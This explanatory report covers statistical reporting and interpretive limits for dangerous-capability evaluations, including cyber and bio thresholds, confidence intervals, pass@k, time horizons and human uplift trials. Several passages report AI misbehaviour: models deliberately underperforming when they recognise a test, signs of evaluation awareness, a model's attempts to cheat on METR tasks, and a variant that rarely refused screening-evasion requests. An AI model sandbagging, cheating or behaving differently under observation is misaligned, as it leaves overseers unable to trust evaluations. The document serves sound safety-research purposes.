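# Reporting metrics and interpretive limits for dangerous-capability evaluations of AI models

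## What a dangerous-capability evaluation reports

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform, or help people perform, seriously harmful tasks, such as building a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. The simplest evaluations are sets of questions. In others, the model works through a task in a simulated network or laboratory, specialists try to get it to produce harmful material, or researchers compare people who have the model's help with people who do not. Testers often substitute a safe task for the harmful one. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one such test, in which OpenAI's flagship model GPT-6.2 Astra had to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms in simulation.

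AI developers run these evaluations on their own models before release, and some also bring in outside testers. Government AI safety and security institutes run them too. The results appear in documents called model reports or system cards. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a proposed standard for such documents, describes the evaluations as a key component of companies' own safety policies, of voluntary commitments to the White House, and of the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

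Company policies are typically based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability, fixed in advance, at which a developer or regulator requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model at the lower one, CB-1, could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity now limits the development of novel weapons. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic judged that the model had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. It then released the same model in two forms: Fable for general use, with safeguards that block certain work in biology and cybersecurity, and Mythos for vetted users, with looser safeguards.

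### From a score to a decision

In a recent example, OpenAI tested GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026, on security flaws in Chrome and its V8 engine that had become public between June and August of that year. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026), a news report on the system card, the model got the target computer to run instructions chosen by the attacker in 53.5% of attempts.

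That figure describes those attempts on those flaws. It reflects the model's general ability to break into browsers only if the flaws resemble the ones a real attacker would exploit, and a publicly known flaw usually has a patch that a careful target will have installed. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe the general problem in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*. A model that answers 60% of a standard set of cybersecurity questions correctly will probably do about as well on further questions from the same set, but real tasks are not drawn from that set.

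A baseline helps readers interpret the score. GPT-6 Astra, the previous model, succeeded in 31.5% of attempts, so the newer model scored 22 percentage points higher. This comparison is fair only if both models had equally good tools, prompts and computing budgets. For judging danger, comparing the model with skilled human attackers or novices may be more useful than comparing it with another model.

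OpenAI next judged that GPT-6.2 Astra had reached Critical, the highest level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the framework's definitions of High capabilities, which "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm", and Critical ones, which "present a meaningful risk of a qualitatively new threat vector". OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. These definitions don't imply a particular success rate on a test, so the framework also uses "indicative thresholds", levels of test performance that OpenAI chooses beforehand as a sign that a model may have reached a capability threshold. This leaves room for judgement both in choosing the levels and in interpreting the results.

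Two of OpenAI's decisions show how much room for judgment there is between test results and a risk rating. When OpenAI placed the earlier GPT-5.6 models below Critical, it pointed out that they could not carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks on hardened targets. Infobae reports that no GPT-6.2 model broke a fully protected target either, and that the 15 hardest challenges stayed unsolved, yet OpenAI judged the new models Critical. The decisions need not conflict, since the tests may have differed, and GPT-6.2 Astra did find and exploit previously unknown flaws in widely used systems in an evaluation by the firm Irregular. But a reader who knew only about the failures on the hardest targets could not have worked out which models were rated Critical.

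One remedy is to state before the test what conclusions different scores would support. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with a hypothetical multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, on which science undergraduates score 60%. The evaluators announce in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacks expert-level skill, since answering such questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work. A score of 60% or more would be only minor evidence that the model has the skill, and would call for further testing.

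Anthropic's recent decisions on CB-2 rest on a wider mix of evidence. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports that the model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across a portfolio of tests and had not improved on several weaknesses that the company had considered disqualifying in the earlier model. Anthropic held its judgement on Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". The thresholds can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists updates to the thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research, and after such an update an unchanged score may support a different conclusion.

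A threshold also does not settle whether a developer releases a model. The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating* reports that only a small group of vetted customers received GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding and exploiting security flaws. Two weeks later, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs*, OpenAI put comparable capabilities on open sale in GPT-6.2. It also tightened the default restrictions on riskier requests, which hinders some legitimate security research. If those restrictions work, PYMNTS goes too far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as defenders. The case for release thus depends on how well the restrictions hold, which the 53.5% does not measure.

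Of the claims based on an evaluation, the claim about risk is the furthest removed from the score. GovAI's *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* is a rare attempt to quantify that risk. It supposes that AI raises the share of science and engineering undergraduates who could synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza by 10 percentage points. In its model, the annual probability of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker might then rise from 0.1% to 0.6%, equivalent to roughly 10,000 expected deaths a year. Every step from the 10-point increase to the estimated deaths relies on historical cases, expert judgement and comparison with similar past events. Reviewers arrived at similar median estimates, but all the forecasts were highly uncertain.

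### Performance, capability and the likelihood of harm

Reports often conflate what a model did in a test, what it can do at its best, and how likely harm is. What the model did also depends on which version the testers had. SecureBio, an outside evaluator, tested several variants of GPT-6.2 Astra that shared the same underlying model but had different safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) says that an early variant with the external biological filters switched off rarely refused requests for help in evading screening. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied an updated variant that refused every such request. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused these requests throughout. The refusal rate from any one of these tests describes the variant tested and is little evidence of what the underlying model knows about biology.

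A model's best performance depends on elicitation, which is the prompting, tools, training and computing budget that testers use to draw it out. Barnett and Thiergart cite the older model GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of one common type of memory flaw on CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark for finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. With better supporting software from Project Naptime, the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. Newer models may depend less on such support, though Barnett and Thiergart thought this very uncertain.

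They conclude that a test can establish a lower bound on capability but never an upper bound. A success shows that the model can do the task. A failure may show only that the testers did not find the right method, so a low score rules out a capability only if they tried hard enough. The 60% rule in the STREAM example allows for the test being easier than real laboratory work, but not for poor elicitation. A model that scores 50% today could pass 60% with better tools.

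Barnett and Thiergart accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to find only the capabilities that attackers could find, and that evaluators have advantages over attackers, such as access to models without safety training and the means to train them further. These advantages shrink if attackers steal the model or its developer publishes it for download. In 2024 the two thought it extremely likely that evaluations were missing dangerous capabilities because testers had not done enough to elicit them. Sufficient elicitation is harder to achieve for a model that acts on its own, since it might use abilities that no tester managed to elicit, or deliberately perform badly in a test that it recognises. Infobae reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than before of recognising when it was being evaluated.

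Even with better elicitation, a benchmark score still depends on some assumptions. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that a score is an inference about capability, which presupposes a theory of what capability is. Averaging across questions treats each question as equally informative. Other methods from educational testing account for how difficult each question is and how sharply it separates strong from weak candidates, so two models with the same percentage correct can receive different ability estimates. Most benchmarks also phrase each question in only one way, although models can be sensitive to small changes in wording.

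Estimating the likelihood of harm requires evidence about the world outside the test. Musheno writes in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* that a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens a constraint on a credible path to harm for a particular actor. Common scores fail to measure this in different ways. *FUSE* (2026), a proposed evaluation framework, notes that a test of hazardous knowledge overstates risk, since a model may know the facts and still refuse to share them. A refusal rate can understate risk, because the few answers the model does give may be usable. Harmfulness ratings cover only the requests the model answered.

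### The comparison with forensic risk assessment

Courts have long asked experts for a similar judgement about people. Forensic risk assessment estimates a person's risk of future violence or other offending, and judges use it when deciding on bail, sentencing and commitment to an institution. *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases* (Slobogin, 2025) distinguishes three methods. In unaided clinical judgement, the evaluator chooses which factors to consider and how to combine them. Structured professional judgement fixes the list of factors but lets the evaluator decide their weight. One well-known instrument lists twenty factors, covering history, clinical condition and management. Actuarial scoring fixes the weights as well. One such instrument gives points for twelve factors, and the evaluator looks up the reoffending rate of people who had similar scores.

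To illustrate the statistics this field relies on, suppose researchers follow 1,000 people after release from prison, and 100 of them commit a violent offence within five years.

- The base rate is the share of cases in which the outcome occurs, here 10%. A forecast that nobody will offend would be right 90% of the time and would be useless for finding the people most at risk.
- A confidence interval is a range computed from a sample by a method that covers the true value in a stated share of repeated samples, usually 95%. Treated as a sample from a larger population, these 1,000 people give an interval of about 8% to 12%.
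- Discrimination is how well a score ranks the people who offend above those who do not. If the instrument sorts 500 people into a low band, 300 into a middle band and 200 into a high band, and 20, 30 and 50 of them offend, it discriminates to some degree.
- Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match the frequencies later observed. Forecasts of 4%, 10% and 25% for the three bands would match exactly. Forecasts of 8%, 20% and 50% would rank everyone in the same order and be twice too high.

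Anthropic's reasoning about CB-2 resembles structured professional judgement, because the company looks at a set of tests and weighs them without a fixed formula. A score threshold announced in advance looks more actuarial, but it lacks the outcome data that lets an actuarial evaluator look up how often people with a given score went on to offend. The 60% threshold in the STREAM example is based on the performance of novices rather than on any record of harm from models that scored above or below it.

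Slobogin argues that expert testimony about risk in legal cases should address which harm is predicted, over what period, and what measures could prevent it. Many risk-assessment instruments do not identify the relevant harm, because their developers counted simple assaults or even any crime, while the law may require a risk of serious violence. A claim that a model poses "low risk" needs the same details before anyone can check it.

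Courts and AI developers both make high-stakes decisions about danger based on tests, and errors in either direction can cause serious harm. A court may detain someone who would have harmed nobody, or release someone who goes on to kill. Similarly, a developer may block legitimate researchers' work, or sell the public a tool for serious attacks. The analogy is limited because testers can do things with a model that no evaluator can do with a defendant. They can copy it, run it repeatedly, and have its developer change it before release, as OpenAI did after SecureBio's finding.

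## Success rates from repeated test runs

Testers can run the same model many times on the same task and report how often it succeeds, as well as whether it can succeed at all. To interpret a success rate, readers also need the number of tasks, the number of runs per task, the confidence interval and how it was calculated. A rate of 30% might come from one task run ten times or from 1,000 tasks run once each, and the second result supports much broader conclusions.

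### An interval for one task

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and AISI estimates that a person would need about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that this Anthropic model had completed the attack in 3 of 10 runs. No model had completed it before. In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer checkpoint (saved version) of the same model had completed it in 6 of 10 runs.

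The standard error measures how much a success rate would typically vary from one set of runs to the next. For an observed rate p in n independent runs, it is

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 3 successes in 10 runs, the standard error is 14 percentage points. The most common 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed rate, here from 2% to 58%. This normal approximation assumes that rates from repeated sets of runs follow a bell curve, and that the observed rate is close enough to the true one to give the right standard error. Both assumptions are unreliable with only ten runs. One success in ten gives an interval that starts at −9%, which is impossible. No successes in ten gives a standard error of zero, which wrongly implies that the model is certain never to succeed.

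The Wilson interval avoids both problems. It contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, with the standard error calculated from the true rate instead of the observed one. With z = 1.96, its limits are

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Successes | Normal 95% interval | Wilson 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 2% to 58% | 11% to 60% |
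| 6 of 10 | 30% to 90% | 31% to 83% |
| 0 of 10 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 28% |
| 30 of 100 | 21% to 39% | 22% to 40% |
| 0 of 100 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 4% |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) tested such methods in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints*. The CLT, or central limit theorem, justifies the normal approximation for large samples. They simulated 80,000 evaluations with known true success rates and counted how often each kind of interval contained the true rate. With 100 questions, the normal 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer questions. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed results, also failed on small samples. For example, if all ten runs fail, every resample contains only failures. Wilson intervals performed well, as did Bayesian intervals that started by treating every success rate as equally likely.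 The "exact" Clopper–Pearson method guarantees at least the stated coverage but usually gives a wider interval than necessary.

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends the normal approximation for evaluations with many questions. The choice of method matters little for those, as the row for 30 of 100 already suggests, but many dangerous-capability tests are much smaller.

Fisher's exact test, a standard comparison of two success rates, gives a p-value of about 0.37 for the difference between the newer and older checkpoints. If the checkpoints were equally capable and nine of the twenty runs succeeded, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 37% of the time. This is not the probability that the checkpoints are equally capable. Bowyer and colleagues note that Fisher's test is overly cautious with small samples. Their Bayesian method, applied to these runs,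 gives about a 90% probability that the newer checkpoint has the higher success rate. The runs therefore suggest an improvement but don't rule out chance. AISI would need roughly 40 runs of each checkpoint to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise from 30% to 60%.

Other results also point to an improvement. The newer checkpoint completed a second network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the older one had never completed it.

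AISI also counted how many steps each model completed. The older checkpoint averaged 22 of the 32, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Step counts help distinguish between models that never finish, but the steps within a run depend on each other, because a model that gets stuck early may never reach the later ones. Ten runs of 32 steps therefore give ten observations of progress, not 320. AISI's charts show the range between the best and worst run, which is not a confidence interval. The range tends to widen as testers add runs, and at the full budget of 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), some models had ten runs and others only five.

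### One attempt or many

Someone who can try an attack repeatedly needs only one success. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each of ten independent attempts, the chance that it fails all ten is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, so it succeeds at least once about 97% of the time.

*A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) describes three measures. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k is the chance that all k succeed. Pass^k matters to someone who needs the model to be dependable. At a 30% success rate, pass^3 is under 3%.

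The 97% figure applies to a real attack only if the attempts are independent and failures have no consequences for the attacker. The Last Ones had no active defenders, and AISI did not penalise the models for setting off security alerts. On a defended network, one failed attempt might lead the defenders to block the next nine. Even without defenders, the true single-attempt rate is uncertain. The Wilson limits for 3 successes in 10 attempts imply a ten-attempt success rate from 68% to nearly 100%.

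If testers have c successes in n runs, they can estimate pass@k by calculating the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain at least one success:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With 3 successes in 10 runs, the estimate for five attempts is 92%. For ten attempts it is 100%, because the only possible group of ten runs contains a success. Testers need many more than ten runs to estimate a ten-attempt rate well.

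Evaluators should calculate pass@k for each task in a benchmark and then average the results, because pass@k can't be calculated from the average success rate alone. A model that averages 30% might have a 30% chance on every task, in which case ten attempts would solve about 97% of the tasks. It might instead always solve 30% of the tasks and never solve the rest, in which case ten attempts would still solve 30%. Similarly, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 53.5% of its attempts to exploit browser flaws, but it might exploit each flaw about half the time or about half the flaws every time. More attempts would help an attacker much only in the first case.

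The choice of measure can also change which model looks better. Milletarì and Kundu compared two versions of the open model Qwen-3.8-27b, one of which had received further training on business tasks. In customer support for a bank, the training raised the average single-attempt success rate from 48% to 62%. Across all five business settings, the overall gap between the two versions was no longer statistically significant at five attempts and had almost disappeared at twenty. The training seems mainly to have made the model more consistent on tasks it could already sometimes solve. In a dangerous-capability evaluation, reporting only the single-attempt rate could make such a change look like a new skill.

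### What zero successes allow

When a model fails every run, the useful figure is the highest true success rate that remains plausible. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which n failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 10 runs succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper bound on the success rate is about 26%. If none of 100 succeeds, it is about 3%. The Wilson limits in the table are slightly higher because they are two-sided, with 2.5% in each tail. Dividing 3 by the number of runs approximates the one-sided bound well once there are a few dozen runs. To bring that bound below 1%, testers need at least 299 runs with no successes.

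These bounds offer little reassurance if an attacker can retry. If the true success rate is at the upper bound for n failed runs, another n attempts have a 95% chance of at least one success. A model that failed all ten test runs could still be likely to succeed at least once in an attacker's ten attempts.

The results on Cooling Tower show why such failures should be read cautiously. If the older checkpoint failed ten times, its true success rate could still have been 20%, since a model with that rate fails ten times in a row about 11% of the time. Comparing 0 of 10 with the newer checkpoint's 3 of 10 would give a p-value of 0.21. AISI also noted that the older checkpoint got stuck in the office part of the network, so its failure did not necessarily show that it was bad at attacking industrial control systems. The bounds account only for chance, and a model that failed because of weak elicitation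 or a faulty task could do much better.

### A fixed benchmark and the wider class of tasks

The older checkpoint's interval of 11% to 60% applies only to The Last Ones. A thousand more runs would narrow the interval but would not measure how the model performs on other company networks.

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published as NIST AI 800-3, distinguishes benchmark accuracy from generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on a fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is its performance on all potential questions similar to those in the set, and claims about danger almost always concern this wider class of questions.

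With M tasks and N runs at each, the uncertainty about the wider class has two parts:

variance of the average = (B + W/N)/M

Here B is the variance between tasks in the model's true success rate, and W is the variance of a single run on a given task, averaged across tasks. The standard error is the square root of the total. More runs reduce only W/N, while more tasks reduce both parts. B drops out when the result applies only to a fixed benchmark and isn't generalised to other tasks.

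Milletarì and Kundu simulated 20 runs on each of 20 tasks, with an average success rate of 48%. The standard error was 2.0 percentage points for those 20 tasks and 7.3 points for the wider class of tasks. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would give 2.5 points, which is too large for the 20 tasks and almost three times too small for the wider class.

Extra runs per question soon bring little benefit. Miller gives an example where the model's chance of success is spread evenly between 0 and 100% across questions. Going from one run per question to two reduces the variance of the average score by a third, but even unlimited runs would reduce it by only two thirds. He also advises against lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls how random its answers are, just to make the results more consistent. This can change the average score and increase the variation between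 questions.

All these formulas assume that the tasks are independent draws from the wider class. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities often choose tasks deliberately, for instance to cover each stage of an attack, and running the tasks more times will not correct an unrepresentative selection. For a test with only two networks, it may be more honest to report the results on those networks and make no numerical claim about others.

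#### Questions that belong together

Questions often come in related groups, or clusters, such as several questions about one text. A model that misunderstands the text may get them all wrong, so ten related questions provide less information than ten unrelated ones. Clustered standard errors account for this by adding a term for each pair of questions in the same cluster:

SE²(clustered) = SE² + (1/n²) × Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)

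The sum includes every such pair in both orders. Here sᵢ and sⱼ are the scores on the two questions, and s̄ is the average score. The added term is positive if the scores in a cluster tend to be high or low together. When Miller applied the correction to results from Anthropic models on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error roughly tripled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it rose by only a tenth.

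A biology test with ten questions on each of six laboratory procedures would need the same correction for clustering, but six clusters are too few for it to work reliably. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, normal intervals adjusted for clustering were still too narrow for small samples. Only the intervals from a Bayesian model that included the clusters had the right coverage at every sample size they tried.

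Evaluations may often understate their uncertainty. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Messing found standard errors from typical evaluation methods to be 40 to 60% too small. If so, the correct confidence intervals would be about 1.7 to 2.5 times as wide as those reported.

#### Mixed models

NIST AI 800-3 recommends considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate the AI model's ability and the questions' difficulty together. In a simple version, the log-odds of a correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability of a correct answer, equal the AI model's ability minus the question's difficulty. The statistical model treats the difficulties as draws from a common distribution, so once fitted, it can estimate performance on questions outside the test.

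Keller and colleagues tried this on 22 AI models and three benchmarks. Their estimates of generalized accuracy were similar to those from simpler averages but had narrower intervals. NIST's *New Report* (2026), which summarizes the work, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed benchmark but not on the wider class. So a claim that one model is "significantly better" depends on which accuracy the evaluator means.

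Mixed-effects models can also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. A group of AI models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on judging whether arguments were logically valid. Their results on repeats of the same question were more consistent for the table problems than for the arguments, but their performance varied more from one table problem to another. For a dangerous capability, high variation between tasks would suggest that an AI model reliably succeeds at some of them, even if its average is modest.

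The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, such as how difficulties are distributed. Evaluators can check some of these assumptions against the data, but a small test provides little data for doing so.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at AISI, presents a hierarchical Bayesian framework intended to work even with fewer than 20 data points per evaluation. Hierarchical models share information between related tasks, so an estimate based on a few runs moves further towards the average for similar tasks than one based on many runs. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) applies HiBayES to tests of AI agents. The best-fitting version grouped tasks within benchmarks and included the effects of the prompt, tool access, temperature and number of tokens. Adding a further level for the subject area made the fit slightly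 worse. Sharing information helps only where tasks are similar, and moving estimates towards the average could make a single unusually dangerous skill look less alarming.

### Comparing models on the same tasks

When two models attempt the same questions, evaluators can take the difference between their scores on each question and calculate the standard error of those differences. Questions that are hard for both models then add less noise. The paired standard error is

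SE(paired) = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2r × SE_A × SE_B)

where r is the correlation between the two models' scores. With equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference. This improvement costs nothing except the publication of question-level results, or at least of the correlation. Readers who have only the two average scores must use the wider, unpaired interval.

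Even paired tests can be too small to detect important differences. In one of Miller's examples, a test needs 969 independent questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3 percentage points. In another, a test with 198 questions has the same chance of detecting a difference of 13 points with one run per question, or 7.5 points with ten. Evaluators who report that a new model was "not significantly better" than the last should therefore also report the smallest improvement the test could reliably detect.

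The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and some of these will probably look different by chance. In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) uses a mixed model to extend Miller's paired and clustered methods to several models. He tested this approach on six models' answers to 1,497 shared questions and concluded that claims about ranking need to account for both the pairing of answers by question and the number of comparisons.

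### Time horizons

An average success rate depends on how hard the chosen tasks are. METR, a research non-profit that evaluates AI models, instead relates success to task length, measured by how long human experts take. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's time horizon as the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed at a given rate, such as 50%.

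Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* describes the method. METR times people on a set of software tasks, runs each model about eight times on each task, and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

probability of success = 1/(1 + (t/h)^s) 

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% horizon and s determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability is 50%. It reaches 80% at h/4^(1/s), so the 80% horizon is always shorter, and the gap depends on the slope. For a model with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the 80% horizon is two and a half hours if s is 1, but under 40 minutes if s is 0.5. Neither figure is the length of time for which the model can work without stopping.

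AISI uses the same approach for cybersecurity and reports the 80% horizon, which was 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI says this figure applies only to tasks similar to those in its tests. Just over a third of the tasks had timed attempts by people, and AISI relied on expert estimates of how long the rest would take.

To locate the horizon precisely, testers need shorter tasks that the model mostly completes and longer tasks that it mostly fails. METR's 95% interval for Mythos Preview's 50% horizon ran from 8.5 to 55 hours because the model failed too few of the longest tasks. Its successes ruled out a short horizon, but there was little evidence of where its performance would decline. The same problem had already appeared with Claude Opus 4.6, for which *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports an estimate of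 12 hours with an interval of 5 to 66 hours.

AISI ran into the same limit. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six in every run. AISI calculates its intervals by repeatedly resampling the tasks and runs and refitting the curve each time. With almost no failures on long tasks, small changes in the sample can move the upper end of the interval a long way. Adding longer tasks would help with this, but more runs on the same six would make little difference.

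Changing the tasks can also change the estimates. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, it recalculated the time horizons of 14 models, and most of the new values fell within the earlier confidence intervals. In METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (2026), the model's time horizon depended heavily on how the evaluators treated its attempts to cheat.

METR revised the tests again in November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that would take people far longer and more open-ended ones. If current models fail enough of the longer tasks, the upper limits should tighten. The open-ended tasks are harder to score. In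 one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. The more designs the models submitted, the stronger the evidence that they rarely produce useful ones.

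## Effect sizes from controlled trials with people

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help, whereas a success rate describes what the model does by itself. Researchers randomly assign people to work with or without the model and compare the two groups' results. People who choose to use AI may already be more skilled or motivated, but with random assignment, such differences between the groups arise only by chance, which the statistics can account for.

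Researchers must also decide what the comparison group may use. Anthropic compares its models with the most easily accessible alternative, the internet, so its trials measure what a model adds to ordinary searching. Search engines now show AI answers. Unless researchers block these, the comparison group gets some of the same help, which reduces the measured uplift.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

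*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant hands-on experience. They assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety classifiers. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Everyone first received four hours of training in using AI.

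Between June and August 2025, participants had 39 four-hour sessions to complete five harmless tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The tasks were measuring small volumes of liquid, growing cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Participants received goals but no protocols or technical guidance, and had to pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Staff assessed the samples without knowing which group had produced them.

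The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks: cell culture, DNA assembly and virus production. In the model group, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the internet group. The models gave no detectable advantage, even though one of them, OpenAI's o3, had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

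### Differences, ratios and standardized scores

An effect size is a number for how large a difference is. For a pass/fail outcome, let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. The three common measures are

risk difference = p₁ − p₀

risk ratio = p₁/p₀

odds ratio = [p₁/(1 − p₁)] / [p₀/(1 − p₀)]

"Risk", a term from medicine, here means the chance of success. The table applies the measures to the core sequence and to cell culture, the task on which the models seemed to help most. In cell culture, 68.8% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group.

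| Measure | Core sequence (95% interval) | Cell culture (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Risk difference | −1.4 points (−9.9 to 6.9) | 13.6 points (−1.8 to 28.1) |
| Risk ratio | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Odds ratio | 0.78 | 1.79 |

The odds ratio is close to the risk ratio when success is rare, but further from 1 when success is common. For cell culture, success was 25% more likely, but a reader could mistake the odds ratio of 1.79 for a 79% increase. Researchers often report odds ratios because logistic regression produces them. The two success rates and the risk difference are usually clearer to readers.

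Risk ratios can mislead when the baseline is near zero. Suppose a model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000. The risk ratio is 5, but only four more people in every thousand succeed. If a model raises the rate from 40% to 60%, the ratio is 1.5, but 200 more people in every thousand succeed. The larger ratio may still matter if a great many people might attempt the task, because five times as many of them could now do it. Readers need to know the baseline to judge this.

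Ratios based on a few successes are also unstable. If two more people in the model group had finished the core sequence, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79. If nobody in the internet group had finished, the ratio would have been undefined.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) on eight sets of computer-based tasks. This much-quoted result is missing a baseline, so it could describe a rise from 5% to 21% or from 20% to 83%. The uplift was clearly larger than in the laboratory trial, but the tasks did not require anyone to handle cells or equipment.

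For a graded score, such as marks for a written plan, the usual measure is Cohen's d. It divides the difference between the group averages, m₁ and m₀, by the typical spread of scores within the groups:

d = (m₁ − m₀)/s

s = √{[(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²]/(n₁ + n₀ − 2)}

Here n₁ and n₀ are the group sizes, and s₁ and s₀ are the standard deviations of their scores. If the average rises from 50 to 60 marks and the standard deviation is 20, d is 0.5. The same ten-mark rise gives a d of 1 in a more uniform group with a standard deviation of 10, so researchers should report the raw difference too. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread, d also converts into the AUC, a ranking measure common in research on violence risk. Neither d nor the AUC measures whether the better plans would work.

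### What "no significant difference" leaves open

Hong and colleagues used a one-sided Fisher's exact test, which can detect only an advantage in the model group. The p-value was 0.76, which is no evidence of uplift, but a p-value does not measure how much uplift might have gone undetected.

The interval for the risk difference does. Newcombe's method builds it from the Wilson limits for each group, which are 2.0% to 12.6% with the models and 2.8% to 14.5% without. If D is the observed difference, and l and u are a group's lower and upper limits, then

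lower limit = D − √[(p₁ − l₁)² + (u₀ − p₀)²]

upper limit = D + √[(u₁ − p₁)² + (p₀ − l₀)²]

This gives a range of −9.9 to 6.9 percentage points, so the models could have lowered the success rate, had no effect, or raised it. An increase of 6.9 points would have more than doubled the internet group's rate of 6.6%.

#### Power

Statistical power is the probability that a trial will find a significant effect if a true effect of a given size exists. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

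n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₀(1 − p₀)]/(p₁ − p₀)²

For a one-sided test at the 5% level with 90% power, z_α is 1.645 and z_β is 1.282. The researchers expected success rates of 18.8% without the models and 40.4% with them. The formula then gives 72 people per group, close to the 75 they planned for.

Far fewer people succeeded than expected, and outside forecasters had also been too optimistic. Before the trial, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed biosecurity experts, virologists and people with strong forecasting records (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*). Hong and colleagues give the forecasts as 12% and 27%. With a true baseline of 6.6%, a trial would need about 350 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling.

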